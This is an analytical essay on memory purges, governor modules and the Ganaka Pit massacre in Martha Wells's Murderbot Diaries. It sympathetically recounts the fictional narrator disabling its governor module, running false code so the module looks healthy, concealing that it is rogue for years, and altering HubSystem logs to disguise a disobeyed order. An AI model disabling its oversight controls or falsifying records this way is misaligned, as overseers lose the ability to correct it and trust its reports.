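# Memory purges of security units in Martha Wells's Murderbot Diaries

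## What is a SecUnit, and what does a memory purge do to it?

The Murderbot Diaries is a science fiction series by the American author Martha Wells. Its narrator is a security guard, part machine and part cloned human tissue, that a company owned and rented out to clients. The narrator has no gender, goes by "it", and privately calls itself Murderbot. Wells began the series in May 2017 with the novella *All Systems Red* and published the novellas *Artificial Condition*, *Rogue Protocol* and *Exit Strategy* in 2018. The novel *Network Effect* followed in 2020, the novella *Fugitive Telemetry* in 2021, the novel *System Collapse* in 2023, and *Platform Decay*, the eighth book, in May 2026. The series also includes a few short stories. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Wells, Martha*, the first novella and *Network Effect* each won the Hugo, Nebula and Locus awards, and a television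 adaptation began in 2025.

The name Murderbot comes from a massacre at Ganaka Pit, a mining installation where the narrator killed people it was there to guard. Afterwards its owner, which the narrator calls only "the company", deleted its memory of the event, a procedure known as a memory purge, and sent it back to work. The purge was incomplete, so the narrator still remembered pieces of the massacre but did not know how the killing came about.

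### A rented guard

Most of the early story takes place in the Corporation Rim, a region of space that corporations govern. The Company sells bonds and security to expeditions there. A bond works roughly like insurance, and clients who want one rent a SecUnit, or Security Unit, as part of the agreement. SecUnits are one kind of construct, the series' term for a being that combines machine parts with cloned human tissue. ComfortUnits, which owners use for sex, are another. A bot is a machine intelligence with no organic tissue, so the narrator, a SecUnit, is not a bot, even though it calls itself Murderbot.

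Rim law treats constructs as property. In *Artificial Condition* (Wells, 2018), the narrator crosses a crowded transit station less than a week after its escape and reflects that it is "still property", although the Company no longer has it on its books. The Company shipped SecUnits to their contracts as cargo. Between contracts, it kept the narrator in a repair cubicle, in a transport box or on standby, and the narrator learns from a news report the name of the station where it was stored. Križková (2024), in *The Diary of the Artifically Inteligent Android*, a master's thesis on the series, collects more passages like these, in which constructs are listed in inventories as equipment and legally count as weapons. SuperSummary's study guide to the fourth novella, *Exit Strategy*, recounts how the Company demands an expensive extra bond before one of its gunships will carry the narrator out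 of danger, because its rules class the narrator as an "unsecured deadly weapon".

Preservation, an independent society outside the Rim, is kinder but has no settled place for constructs either. It treats bots as citizens and assigns each of them a human guardian. The narrator remarks that constructs are sometimes classed with bots and sometimes with deadly weapons. After the narrator saved her survey team, Dr. Ayda Mensah, a Preservation leader, bought it from the Company. In *Home* (Wells, 2021), a short story told from her point of view, Mensah thinks that SecUnits slip between the existing protections even in Preservation. Her colleague Dr. Bharadwaj, who is planning a documentary, criticizes the Rim much more harshly. She calls it a slave state, and calls the making of constructs "a mental slavery as well as a physical one", since indentured human workers can at least think their own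 thoughts. Bharadwaj is writing to persuade and owes the narrator her life, but her phrase fits the machinery that owners put inside a construct's head.

Security companies seem to use human brain tissue in their equipment to save on wages. The narrator explains in *Artificial Condition* that the designers originally wanted constructs to have a pre-sentient intelligence, about the level of a simple bot. But nobody can put something that dim in charge of security without also paying for human supervisors, who are expensive. So the makers raised the intelligence, which brought anxiety and depression as side effects. Mensah calls the result a "hellish compromise". The narrator does not mention brain tissue in this passage, but *Rebel Cyborgs* (Menendez, 2022) makes the connection, saying that the tissue apparently gives constructs more mental flexibility and was the cheaper choice. Križková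 reads it the same way and adds that better decisions make a better weapon. The Company then needed a way to make these more intelligent constructs obey.

### The governor module

Owners control bots through their programming. Slocombe and Dennis (2021) point out in *Enforcing Machine Ethics* that only constructs in the series carry a governor module. They attribute the need for it to the construct's human material, which makes it harder to predict. The module is a device in the construct's head that monitors its behaviour and physically punishes disobedience. In a line from *Fugitive Telemetry* that Menendez quotes, the module sends a power surge through the brain that "fries little pieces of our neural tissue". If the mistake is bad enough, the module destroys the whole brain.

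The rules in the books range from sensible to petty. A SecUnit has to stay within a hundred metres of at least one living client. The narrator explains that if dead clients counted, a SecUnit could kill one and carry the body around. It may not hack other systems unless a human tells it to. It has to speak respectfully to clients even when they are about to get themselves killed by accident, because HubSystem, the computer that runs a habitat, could log the rudeness and trigger a punishment. The research ship *Perihelion*, a powerful machine intelligence that the narrator nicknames ART, tells the narrator not to sulk. The narrator answers that SecUnits don't sulk because they would be punished for it, and attaches some brief recordings of what the punishment felt like. In the short story "Compulsory", the narrator says the module used to control 93 percent of its behaviour.

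It is less clear whether the module also affects a construct's desires. Slocombe and Dennis think it stops only actions, and their best evidence is a ComfortUnit in *Artificial Condition*. Its module is working, yet it wants to kill its owner, who knows this and is not worried. It also manages to hide the words "Please help me" in malicious code that it sends to the narrator. So a construct with a working module can hate its owner and even ask a stranger for help, as long as it doesn't attack the owner itself. However, Slocombe and Dennis also cite a remark in *All Systems Red* about impulses from the organic parts that the governor "is supposed to squash". The remark may mean only that the module stops such impulses from becoming actions. The ComfortUnit seems to be the stronger evidence, because the reader sees its module at work.

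After the massacre, the Company retrieved the narrator and installed a new module, which the narrator later disabled. At some point the narrator had received a download that happened to include the specifications of all the Company's systems. It used these to work out the module's codes and switch it off, hoping to prevent a second massacre. Slocombe and Dennis reasonably find this puzzling, since a module that punishes unauthorised hacking should have punished the hacking of itself. They suggest that it may have detected no intention to do harm, or may not have recognised what the narrator was doing. It might also be possible, they add, for anyone with the right code to switch it off.

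The series calls a construct rogue when its governor module no longer controls it. The few serials that feature SecUnits cast them as villains or villains' minions, and clients expect them to turn into killers without warning. The narrator told nobody it was rogue, ran false code to make the module look healthy, and kept working for some 35,000 hours, or about four years, while it watched serials. In "Compulsory", a miner is about to die at the bottom of a shaft, and HubSystem orders the narrator to stay where it is. The narrator jumps in and saves her. To hide this, it alters HubSystem so that the system registers the rescue as its own order.

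### What the Company deletes and what it cannot reach

A purge damages a kind of memory that humans lack. A SecUnit records what it sees and hears, and can replay it later. In *Home*, Mensah loses the thread of a conversation and thinks, a little enviously, that SecUnit could have replayed it. In the opening chapters of *Exit Strategy*, the narrator wonders how much its face has changed, searches its archive, and finds a dated image from Mensah's suit camera that shows it standing outside the survey team's aircraft. Such memories are exact and timestamped, with other recordings before and after them, so the narrator can check what happened first and who was standing where.

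The owner decides whether to purge a SecUnit. The narrator says the Company purged it "a few times", including after the massacre. In *Artificial Condition*, it lists purging among the things it has lived through, along with countless gunshot wounds, heavy machinery and clients who tortured it for fun. Križková treats memory deletion after an incident like Ganaka Pit as standard procedure. That goes somewhat further than the lines she cites, where the narrator mentions SecUnit purges, in the plural, as a known kind of event but gives no rule for when a company carries one out. It seems safe to infer that purging is a regular practice, but less safe to infer that it follows a fixed procedure.

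Wells describes the effect of a purge more closely than the operation, but readers can infer the order of events. Something happens on a contract that the owner wants erased from the unit's memory. The Company retrieves the SecUnit and deletes the relevant memories from its data storage. After Ganaka Pit, it also installed the new governor module, then hired the unit out again. The unit could evidently still do its job, so the Company must have deleted the episode but left the training, language and combat skills.

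A purge deletes only the memories in a SecUnit's data storage. In *Artificial Condition*, the narrator explains that purges of SecUnits are "always partial" because they cannot wipe memory from organic neural tissue. The incomplete Ganaka Pit purge was therefore not a technician's mistake. The narrator faces the same limit in *Exit Strategy*, when it wishes it could delete its memory of a fight with a combat bot. It can clear its data storage, but the memory would remain in the organic parts of its head.

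Bots, by contrast, seem to lose deleted memories completely. The narrator deletes itself from bots' memories several times to avoid being traced. A bot that guards a commercial dock loses every record of their meeting, and a friendly cargo ship loses the last traces of the narrator's trip. Nothing suggests that either keeps an impression afterwards, and given how they are built, it is hard to see where they would store one.

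The governor module is the only device the Company has that acts on the organic tissue, and it can only burn it. To remove the last of a memory this way, the Company would presumably have to destroy some of the brain that lets a SecUnit work without a supervisor. Wells never spells this out, but it follows from the two mechanisms as she describes them, so using human tissue in SecUnits to save money also limits what their owners can make them forget.

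The narrator therefore lost its recording of Ganaka Pit, and with it the order of events and their causes. It tells ART that it went rogue on a mining contract and killed a large number of clients, but that it does not know how this happened. Its governor module may have failed catastrophically, or the narrator may have hacked the module in order to kill. A minute of intact recording might have shown which, but without one the narrator has to travel to the mine to find out.

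The purge left impressions and feelings in the organic tissue with no record to explain them, which can be called the residue. The narrator says that the images "hung around like ghosts". The narrator also still knows that people died and that it killed them, and it dreads the whole subject, a feeling Križková describes as remorse and trepidation. The residue is enough to make the narrator afraid of itself, but it is nearly useless as evidence of what happened, because a vivid image of a killing looks the same whether the killer chose to act or had lost control of its body.

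### Rebuilding a mind from a television serial

Near the end of *Exit Strategy*, the narrator's memory breaks down a second time, by accident, and we learn more about the organic part from how it recovers. The narrator and its friends have escaped from a hostile station aboard a Company gunship. A pursuing ship attacks with sentient code that starts to take the gunship's systems apart. According to SuperSummary, the narrator merges its consciousness with the gunship's bot pilot to fight the code. Together they lure it into an empty shuttle, using dull recordings from an earlier job as bait, and eject the shuttle for the gunship to destroy. The strain causes a catastrophic system failure that leaves the narrator's mind in fragments.

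Murderbot regains consciousness in the medical unit of a Preservation ship and takes 37 hours to rebuild its memory, holding conversations before it has finished. The first section of storage it recovers intact contains *The Rise and Fall of Sanctuary Moon*, its favourite serial, which it has watched many times. Going through the episodes again helps restore its neural connections, and it works outwards from its feelings about the show to the rest of what it knows.

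The organic tissue seems to have kept the links between things as the narrator's feelings about them. The study guide mentions emotional associations but not where they reside. The tissue is the likely place, because Križková quotes a line from *System Collapse* in which the narrator says that media "could actually rewrite organic neural processes". If so, years of *Sanctuary Moon* would have left a physical mark in the brain, and the recovered episodes would have matched it.

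A purge causes the opposite kind of damage. After the collapse, at least some of the narrator's recordings were intact but it couldn't find its way among them, so its feelings could lead it back to the record. After Ganaka Pit, its tissue was intact but the Company had deleted the record. The narrator still had feelings connected to what happened, but it could not reconstruct the memory from them, so it needs evidence from outside its own head.

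### Feeling without memory in human patients

Human beings can also keep a feeling after forgetting the event that caused it. Neurologists have observed something like this split between record and feeling, which might otherwise look like a plot convenience. Wells does not, however, present the purge as a model of amnesia.

Feinstein, Duff and Tranel (2010) studied five patients with severe damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain in *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia*. The hippocampus moves short-term memories into long-term storage, and without it people forget new experiences within minutes. The patients watched about 20 minutes of sad film clips on one day and happy ones on another. Scientific American's *Happy or sad, emotions persisted beyond remembering an event* lists a funeral from *Steel Magnolias* among the sad scenes and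 practical jokes from a home-video show among the happy ones. Five people with healthy memories served as a comparison group. Everyone reported their feelings before the clips, straight after them, after a memory test, and about half an hour later.

When tested five to ten minutes after the films ended, the patients remembered almost nothing. The comparison group recalled six to eight times as many details, according to National Geographic's *Amnesiacs show that emotions linger long after memories fade*. Medical Xpress (2010) reported that a healthy person remembers about 30 details, while one patient remembered none. She had cried for several minutes during the sad clips, and her sadness lasted well over half an hour after the films. Both happiness and sadness persisted in all five patients.

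The study had only five patients, but people with this injury are rare and the effect appeared in all five. The time span is a bigger problem for the comparison, because Feinstein and colleagues followed a mood for half an hour, whereas the narrator's residue has lasted about four years. *Like a rolling stone*, a 2022 article on psychotherapy with amnesic patients, reviews evidence that people with profound amnesia can learn the emotional value of experiences and base decisions on it. That is closer to a lasting residue than a passing mood is. The injuries still differ, because the patients' brains failed to store the films, while the narrator stored its memory of the massacre and its owner deleted the file. The narrator also keeps images, and the worst-affected patient had none.

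Another result bears more directly on the narrator. Sadness lasted longer in the patients than in the healthy volunteers, and Feinstein suspects this was because they could not tell where it came from and so had no way to deal with it. Merel Kindt, who researches fear memories, told National Geographic that the team could easily have tested this by giving the participants an explicit reason for their sadness, and regretted that it had not. The explanation remains a plausible guess. One of the patients told an interviewer that she simply accepted good feelings, but "when I'm feeling really sad, then I have to find out why".

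## What happened at Ganaka Pit, and how does the narrator find out?

The narrator also has to find out why. At the start of *Artificial Condition*, a few days after leaving Mensah, it decides that it can't spend the rest of its life riding cargo ships and watching serials. It admits that it will only have a plan "once I got the answer to an important question". The answer is at a mining facility on the moon RaviHyral. The narrator finds ART, a university's research ship that will stop there after 21 cycles (a cycle is roughly a day), and trades hundreds of hours of serials, books and music for passage.

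### Two explanations and the questions they leave out

The narrator tells ART where it is going only after shutting itself down for four hours, which ART calls childish. It can say little more than that the Company sent it to a contract at RaviHyral about 35,000 hours (four years) earlier and that it killed clients there.

From this the narrator concludes that either a malfunction made it kill and it hacked its governor module afterwards, or it hacked the module so that it could kill. It thinks a malfunction is more likely, but it wants to be sure. It sounded surer in *All Systems Red*, where it said that it lost control of its systems and hacked the module only afterwards. It has learned nothing about the massacre since then, so that earlier account was a belief it could not check.

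ART asks whether all constructs are so illogical. It tells the narrator to ask whether the killings happened at all before asking why it killed anyone. If they did happen, the narrator should ask whether it caused them itself or some outside influence used it to cause them. If there was an outside influence, the next questions are what the purpose was and who benefited.

This is a good objection. The narrator's two explanations differ mainly in when it hacked the module. Both assume that the massacre happened, that the trouble began inside the narrator's own head, and that nobody else was involved. They also leave out the possibility that the module was working perfectly and a unit killed because somebody with authority over it gave the order.

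The narrator oddly overlooks outside control, even though somebody had recently tried to control it. In *All Systems Red*, a hostile SecUnit pushed a combat override module into the narrator's neck, and the survey team removed the module before it finished loading. Slocombe and Dennis quote the narrator, who says such a module turns a SecUnit into "a gun puppet".

ART also questions whether the narrator hacked its module before the massacre. The narrator insists that it could have, since it is a rogue unit now and must have the ability. ART asks why nobody checked the module periodically and found the present hack. An owner that had lost a mine full of clients to a hacked module would surely look for hacked modules from then on. The Company missed this one for about four years, so it probably did not blame the massacre on hacking. The argument is suggestive, but the Company might have skipped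 the checks to save money, and Menendez observes that the corporations in these books make everything as cheaply as they can. The narrator's false code might also have passed an inspection.

### An entry in the accident records

ART operates on the narrator to help it pass as human, shortening its arms and legs and changing its code so that it grows body hair. While the narrator recovers aboard the ship, ART tells it what the records of mining accidents on RaviHyral contain. According to SuperSummary's guide to Wells's novella, the massacre took place at a small installation called Ganaka Pit, 57 people died, and the official cause was "equipment failure".

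The entry records where the deaths happened and how many people died, but almost nothing about the cause. Since SecUnits count as equipment, the phrase could refer to guards that turned on their clients, but it could equally refer to a collapsed crane. A reader who knew nothing else would have no reason to think of SecUnits, and the narrator makes the connection only because of the residue. The entry also doesn't give the order of events, so the narrator still doesn't know whether it hacked its module before or after the killings.

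Earlier, in *All Systems Red*, the survey team learns that the narrator, its SecUnit, once malfunctioned and killed 57 people. In the accident records, however, 57 is the number of deaths at the whole installation, and the entry doesn't show that one unit caused them all.

ART and the narrator download a current map of RaviHyral but cannot find Ganaka Pit on it, and the narrator suspects a cover-up. ART did find a formal record of the incident, so TV Tropes, a site where fans catalogue plot devices, is wrong to state that somebody deleted them all. The moon's ownership had also changed. According to the fan-run Murderbot Wiki, several companies held mining rights there until one of them, Umro, expanded its claim and let a few of the others stay on as contractors. A closed mine might drop off a map after such a change without anybody wanting to hide it, though the narrator has good reason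 to be suspicious.

### The way into the mine

The narrator can learn nothing more from the accident records, and it also hopes that seeing the place might bring back some of its memory. RaviHyral admits only people with an employment voucher or a pass, so ART persuades the narrator to take a job as a security consultant. Its clients are three researchers, Rami, Maro and Tapan. Their former employer, Tlacey, has seized their data and offered to return it if they come to the moon in person.

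On the way down, a virus attacks the navigation computer of their shuttle. ART takes control remotely and lands the shuttle safely, and most of the passengers never notice. The narrator tells its clients that Tlacey has just tried to kill them. Shortly before it learns what happened at the mine, the narrator sees hostile code make an ordinary shuttle dangerous to everyone on board, though nobody would blame the shuttle.

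The narrator protects the researchers through a tense meeting and an attack by three armed people, arranges a flight off the moon for them, and then goes to look for Ganaka Pit. It and ART have already identified a tunnel that might lead there. The narrator loses contact with ART on the way because the old workings are so deep, and it has to enter the mine and examine the evidence alone.

SuperSummary's account of Wells's chapter describes a dusty, long-abandoned installation. The narrator finds ten empty cubicles in the ready room, where the SecUnits waited between duties, and has an "intense feeling" at the sight. The number of cubicles shows that the mine had housed up to ten SecUnits, so the narrator had probably been one of several guards, but there is no sign in the cubicles of what happened to the others.

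The narrator then plugs itself into the control centre and finds security recordings from shortly before the massacre. In them, two human technicians discuss strange code that has turned up in their security system. They had noticed that something was wrong, but evidently didn't understand it in time.

Since ART is out of contact, the reader has only the narrator's account of what it finds. Slocombe and Dennis warn that the narrator is not very reliable about its own thinking. That matters less here, because it relies on the mine's recordings, not its own memory. It also shows little sign of wanting to clear itself. When it tells ART what it has learned, ART calls this good news, but the narrator feels "awful".

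### How sabotage became a massacre

The code came from another mining installation, whose operators wanted to get their shipment to the cargo transport before Ganaka Pit did. The code was supposed to delay Ganaka Pit by temporarily shutting down its hauler bots, the machines that moved its cargo. The narrator concludes that this was "a sabotage attempt, not a mass murder".

The saboteurs sent their code in an update for the mine's ComfortUnits, intending it to spread to the hauler bots. The code didn't harm the ComfortUnits, but it used their feeds, the wireless connections through which machines and people exchange data, to reach SecSystem, the computer that ran the mine's security. SecSystem then infected the SecUnits, bots and drones. The narrator says everything at the mine that could move by itself "had lost its mind".

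SecSystem was about the worst place for the code to end up. Early in the novella, the narrator says its makers designed it to be practically a component of a company SecSystem. That connection normally lets a SecUnit use a building's cameras, doors and drones as its own. At Ganaka Pit, it also gave the infected system direct access to every armed SecUnit on the site, although the saboteurs had targeted machines that carried things.

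The SecUnits attacked each other as well as the humans, while the bots smashed into anything that moved. If the SecUnits had been revolting against their clients, one would expect them to cooperate, or at least to leave each other alone.

This is a rather strange answer to ART's question about who benefited. The rival mine stood to gain from a late delivery but had no apparent reason to kill 57 people, so an investigator who looked only for someone who wanted them dead could easily have missed the saboteurs.

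### Four ComfortUnits without orders

The mine's four ComfortUnits had unknowingly carried the code into the installation, and they were the only constructs there whose minds it did not affect. They saw the SecUnits fighting each other and decided that the best option was to restore SecSystem to its factory settings through its manual interface.

The plan was sensible because SecSystem was spreading the infection, so a reset might have stopped the attack at its source. The ComfortUnits probably could not have reset it over the feed, since the code had travelled that way. But to use the manual interface they had to walk through the fighting, and they were not built for combat. All four died in the attempt.

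The narrator later stresses that the four ComfortUnits had "no orders and no directive to act". This is remarkable because the rules of the setting don't even allow ComfortUnits to wander about without orders. Slocombe and Dennis infer that a governor module forbids particular actions and otherwise leaves a construct some freedom. That seems right, but it doesn't quite explain why the modules let these four cross the installation. Perhaps protecting clients counted as an exception. The systems that would normally have reported them may also have been too badly infected to do so.

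The narrator counts itself among those the four ComfortUnits were trying to save. This makes sense because their plan to reset SecSystem might have freed the SecUnits from the code as well as protecting the humans from them. At the end of the novella, the narrator disables the governor module of Tlacey's ComfortUnit and says it did so for the four at Ganaka Pit. Slocombe and Dennis call this an illogical analogy, since Tlacey's ComfortUnit might be dangerous and had done nothing to earn the gratitude the narrator felt towards the others. The analogy is a weak reason to trust Tlacey's ComfortUnit, but the narrator doesn't say that it trusts the ComfortUnit, and it frees it only after telling it not to hurt anyone on the transit ring.

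### What the evidence rules out

The findings at the mine rule out what the narrator feared most, that it had hacked its governor module in order to kill. If it had, it would have attacked alone, and the other guards would have tried to stop it. At Ganaka Pit, the SecUnits, bots and drones all malfunctioned together. Bots do not have governor modules, so nothing the narrator did to its own module could have caused them to malfunction.

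The same fact counts against the narrator's preferred explanation, a catastrophic failure of its own module. The narrator was right that it had lost control before it hacked anything, and Slocombe and Dennis therefore treat the discovery as confirming that the malfunction came first. But "malfunction" suggests a fault in the unit, and the cause was code that someone outside the mine had written. ART's suggestion that an outside influence had used the narrator comes closest to what happened, though the saboteurs never meant to use the narrator.

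How the governor module behaved during the attack is less clear. Menendez says that the malware made the narrator's module malfunction, along with those of several other SecUnits and bots. Bots have no governor modules, so this can't be true of them. It is possible for the SecUnits, but the narrator describes the infection passing from SecSystem to the units without singling out their modules. The code could have disabled the module, or taken over the rest of the unit while the module kept working but failed to stop it. The Company installed a new module afterwards, which suggests that it no longer trusted the old one, though it might equally have replaced the part as a precaution.

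Nothing at the mine suggests that the narrator had freed itself by hacking its original governor module before the code arrived, though it is possible. An earlier hack would also make little difference, because disabling the module would presumably not have cut the narrator's connection to SecSystem, so the code would still have reached it.

### The order of events and the count of hours

The sequence is therefore fairly secure. The massacre came first, then the purge and the new governor module, and the hack last.

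Wells's hour counts do not quite fit this sequence. At the opening of *All Systems Red*, the narrator remarks that "well over 35,000 hours or so" have passed since it hacked its module. In *Artificial Condition*, which takes place later, it tells ART that its contract on RaviHyral began approximately 35,000 hours ago. The hack came after the massacre, which came after the start of the contract, so fewer hours should have passed since the hack. Taken literally, the two figures would mean that the hack came first, as the narrator had feared.

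The two figures show that the massacre and the hack both happened about four years before the main story, but they are too imprecise to show how much time passed between them. Both are round, and the one in *All Systems Red* is part of a joke. The narrator adds that it has spent a little under 35,000 of those hours on films, serials, books, plays and music, which would mean it was enjoying something almost constantly for four years. The narrator should know exactly when it hacked the module, but the purge may have left it with only a rough date for the contract.

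### What this particular unit did

The narrator learns from the investigation why the SecUnits at Ganaka Pit killed people, but it does not recover its own recording of the attack, so it still does not know whom it killed or how many. Up to ten SecUnits and an unknown number of bots and drones caused the 57 deaths. The narrator may have killed a large share of the victims, but it may also have spent much of the attack fighting other SecUnits.

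The narrator also does not learn what it was like to be at Ganaka Pit. The images that survived the purge suggest that its brain took in at least some of the scene while the code controlled its body. A security system's recordings could hardly have captured whether the narrator understood what it was seeing or tried to stop.

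## How does the missing memory shape what the narrator believes about itself?

The narrator lived with its uncertainty for about four years before it went back to the mine. In those years it formed a view of itself that turned out to be partly wrong.

### A private name

The narrator calls itself Murderbot, though "never out loud", according to Scalar's *All Systems Red* (2021). The publisher's description of Wells's *Artificial Condition* traces the name to the massacre, as do Slocombe and Dennis. But the narrator also uses the word for SecUnits in general. Križková quotes its remarks that "murderbots aren't allowed to ride with the humans" and that murderbots fight by throwing themselves at the target. The name therefore refers to its job as well as to Ganaka Pit. In Reactor's *The Martha Wells Book Club* (2025), the critic Alex Brown reads the name as a bit of a joke, but also as a way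 for the narrator to embrace what its makers designed it for and how humans see it.

The narrator is half joking when it calls itself Murderbot, since it rarely murders anyone. On the first page of *All Systems Red* it admits that "as a heartless killing machine, I was a terrible failure". But murder means killing on purpose, and the narrator can't remember whether it killed on purpose, so in choosing the name it assumes the worst about itself.

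Slocombe and Dennis suggest that the "bot" in "Murderbot" may be a psychological defence. The narrator is not a bot, and calling itself one may let it avoid thinking about its position as an enslaved being with human parts. This is speculative, but Križková quotes a remark from *Artificial Condition* that gives it some support, in which the narrator finds it harder "to pretend not to be a person" without its armour.

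### The reason for the hack

In *All Systems Red*, the survey team learns about the 57 deaths and the hacked module, and has to consider whether its SecUnit hacked the module to kill. The narrator answers that it lost control first and only later hacked the replacement module. "I hacked it so that it wouldn't happen again," it says, in a passage that Slocombe and Dennis quote. On this account the hack was a safety measure, because a second cheap module could fail as the first had, and switching it off would remove the danger.

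The narrator then admits that it only thinks this is what happened. It knows for certain only that nothing like it has happened since the hack. It adds that the story is better this way, and that it has watched enough serials to know how such a story should go.

The narrator prefers this account partly because it makes a good story, and partly because it was talking to frightened people who had to decide whether to trust it. It sincerely thinks a malfunction is the likeliest explanation, and it tells ART so later, when it has much less to gain. But it presented this belief to the survey team as fact, after acting on it for four years.

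At the mine, the narrator learns that it was wrong to blame a faulty module for the massacre, and that switching off a module would not by itself have kept the hostile code out. Hacking its module probably still made a second massacre less likely, because a working module keeps a SecUnit from detecting and hacking other systems without orders, as the narrator mentions in the first chapter of *System Collapse* (Wells, 2023). With its own module off, the narrator can look for hostile code and lock down its connections.

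### Serials about killers

While they are watching serials together, ART asks the narrator why it dislikes the ones with SecUnits. The narrator replies that these shows give clients what they expect, "heartless killing machines that could go rogue at any second, for no reason". Menendez argues that the narrator dislikes the shows because it fears they are right, and that they led it to question its own partial memory of the massacre.

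The words "for no reason" fit what remains of the narrator's memory uncomfortably well. The Company deleted the cause of the massacre along with the rest of the recording, so to the narrator, the killings seem to have had none. The narrator found in the serials a kind of creature that kills for no reason.

The narrator can tell on most subjects when the serials are wrong. Križková quotes its complaint that a realistic show about SecUnits would have to include "hours of standing around in brain-numbing boredom", which it knows from experience. But it had no such knowledge of Ganaka Pit to check the serials against. Books didn't help either, because it had found no SecUnits in them. It supposes that people can't write from the point of view of something they don't think has one.

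Menendez may give the serials slightly too much weight. Even before it reached the mine, the narrator thought a malfunction more likely than a decision to kill, so the serials had not convinced it otherwise. It also had its own images of the killing, and its clients were visibly afraid of it. Its favourite serial had the opposite effect. In *Exit Strategy*, Križková reports, the narrator says that watching *Sanctuary Moon* made it feel like a person. The serials about killers probably kept the narrator considering the worse explanation when it had no evidence to rule it out.

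After a complete purge, the narrator would have gone back to work falsely believing that it had never harmed a client, but with no reason to think badly of itself. The partial purge left it with a true belief that it had killed people and a horror of having done so. The remaining images didn't show why it had killed them, so it had only serials and nervous clients to judge itself by, and it came to doubt its own character.

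Readers can also mistakenly treat the deaths as murders the narrator committed. Daily Kos' *The Language of the Night* describes the narrator as carrying "the knowledge of 57 murders", although several SecUnits, bots and drones caused those deaths together and none of them chose to kill. Still, the partial memory was more useful than none, because the narrator knew from it that there was something to find out.

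### A life story with a false part

The philosopher Marya Schechtman's theory of identity helps explain what the purge did here. In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), she asks which actions, experiences and traits belong to a person and make them who they are. She sets aside the usual question of what makes someone the same person at two different times. She argues that people partly create their identities by understanding their lives as stories, in which an event gets its meaning from what came before and after it. They need not tell the story aloud or even think it through, and it mostly shows in what they expect, regret and plan for.

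Schechtman sets two conditions on the stories people have about themselves. People have to be able to explain, when asked, why they did what they did and why they feel as they do. The story also has to fit the basic facts, so a man who sincerely believes that he lost the battle of Waterloo does not become Napoleon by believing it.

The narrator fails Schechtman's first requirement for Ganaka Pit, since it can't say why it killed anyone. It does better on the second, because its story has the events in the right order even though it is wrong about the cause of the massacre. Schechtman also allows for ordinary mistakes, especially ones that a person would correct on seeing the evidence, and the narrator travels a long way to look for it.

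The narrator also cannot simply cut the mistake out of its story once it knows better. It hacked its governor module because it believed that a module had failed, so an accurate account of its life has to include that false belief.

A construct evidently doesn't need to be rogue to have a mind, since Tlacey's ComfortUnit hates its owner while its governor module is still working. The novellas therefore don't support the claim in *Exploring the Perils and Triumphs of Queer Friendship When You're a Murderbot* (2018) that the narrator was "not yet sentient" when it killed. If that claim were right, it would avoid the problem, because the killer would be an earlier thing in the same body. The massacre wouldn't be part of the narrator's life, and the narrator would only have inherited the killer's images of it.

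The mine-shaft rescue in "Compulsory" is a harder case for Schechtman. The narrator says that it sometimes does things without being sure why, and Slocombe and Dennis think it made a choice that it didn't recognise as one. If an action belonged to the narrator only so far as it fitted the narrator's story, the massacre would be more its own than the rescue, because only the massacre fits its story of itself as a murderbot. That seems backwards, since the narrator chose the rescue. Schechtman could reply that the story has to fit the facts, and that the rescue is one of them. But then the facts, more than the story, would decide which actions are the narrator's own. Her theory seems to explain well how the narrator came to see itself as Murderbot, but it seems less useful for judging whether that view was correct.

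If she is even partly right, though, the Company changed the story that the narrator could tell about itself when it deleted the memory of what caused the massacre, and so helped to make the narrator the person it became. The Company surely only meant to get a guard that could go back to work, but the narrator was left thinking it might be a murderer, and it switched off its own controls.

### After the discovery

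After the narrator learns the truth about the massacre, it still insists that "I had hacked my governor module". Slocombe and Dennis argue that it claims agency by doing so, since the hack was its own decision and it had no say in the massacre.

Menendez argues for a broader change, in which the narrator realises how far it has absorbed the common picture of SecUnits and begins to work against the corporations, starting with GrayCris, which had tried to kill the survey team. In her account, its low opinion of itself gradually dissolves. The narrator had good reason to go after GrayCris anyway, so the investigation alone doesn't prove that it had come to think better of itself. A file that it makes in *Network Effect* is better evidence. The narrator needs another SecUnit's help and sends it a long compilation of recordings, saying "I want you to know who I am and what I can do". According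 to Menendez, the excerpts show it guarding Mensah and stopping assassins from GrayCris. The narrator therefore chose to explain itself to another SecUnit through its work as a protector.

The narrator's everyday language changes more slowly. In *Fugitive Telemetry*, which takes place before *Network Effect*, it has to pick a name to show on the feed. It considers Rin, a human name it has used before, then a string of numbers that would make people think of a bot, and settles on SecUnit. While deciding, it describes itself as "a killing machine for whichever humans rented me", which is unflattering but does include the renters. In the third chapter of *System Collapse*, it still tells itself "Get it together, Murderbot", and reminds a friend that it has guns in its arms, which is "literally the whole point of me". It is only with *Platform Decay*, in 2026, that a reviewer feels the series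 is "moving away from that epithet" (pagesofjulia, *Platform Decay by Martha Wells (audio)*).

The narrator gets little relief from the truth, partly because what it learned is also frightening. It had feared that it might kill people if nothing stopped it. It now knows that a stranger's code can make it kill people regardless of its wishes or character. It also knows that the people at the mine are dead and that it killed some of them, and it could feel terrible about this even if it isn't to blame.

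The narrator learned the cause from the mine's recordings but did not remember it. It has the same images in its head as before, and now it has an explanation for them. Unlike Feinstein's amnesic patients, it finds out where its bad feeling comes from, but it still feels awful when it tells ART. In *Martha Wells*, a 2024 Locus interview, Wells describes this kind of change in her characters, saying that dealing with something "might not fix anything" but is different from ignoring it. She also says that the narrator's inner voice is very like her own, and that she used it to talk about her anxiety and depression.

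### Can an owner purge a diary?

In *Network Effect*, the narrator reflects that it was a thing before it was a person and that, if it isn't careful, it "could be a thing again". An owner that recaptured it could purge its memory again, so it has good reason to keep an account of its life outside its own head.

Križková thinks the books themselves are such an account, although they have no dated entries and are closer to a memoir than a diary. She points out that the narrator anticipates the reader's surprise and explains things no private record would need, such as how SecUnits fight and that it has no sex. The narrator talks with other machines in data that humans can't read without an interpreter, so it must have translated its story for human readers. She calls the diary an act of defiance because it shows constructs as persons in a society that treats them as equipment.

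Križková's reading suggests that the diary would survive a purge only if someone else had a copy, though she doesn't raise the question herself. A diary kept only in the narrator's own storage would be as easy to delete as any other file. Brown, in Reactor, observes that the first novella reads like a message dictated to Mensah, and if she received it, the Company can't delete it by wiping the narrator. The same is true of the recordings that the narrator sent to another SecUnit, which calls itself Three and which disabled its own governor module after seeing them. An owner could still purge the narrator, but to erase these records it would also have to find Three and everyone else who had a copy.

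The narrator can't use the diary to learn what happened at Ganaka Pit. The diary begins with the survey contract, about four years after the narrator became free, and Križková says it isn't entirely clear why it starts so late. She also argues that the narrator's recorded data make its story precise and accurate, but that is true only of what the Company left in place, so a memoir compiled from the purged archive will have the same gap.

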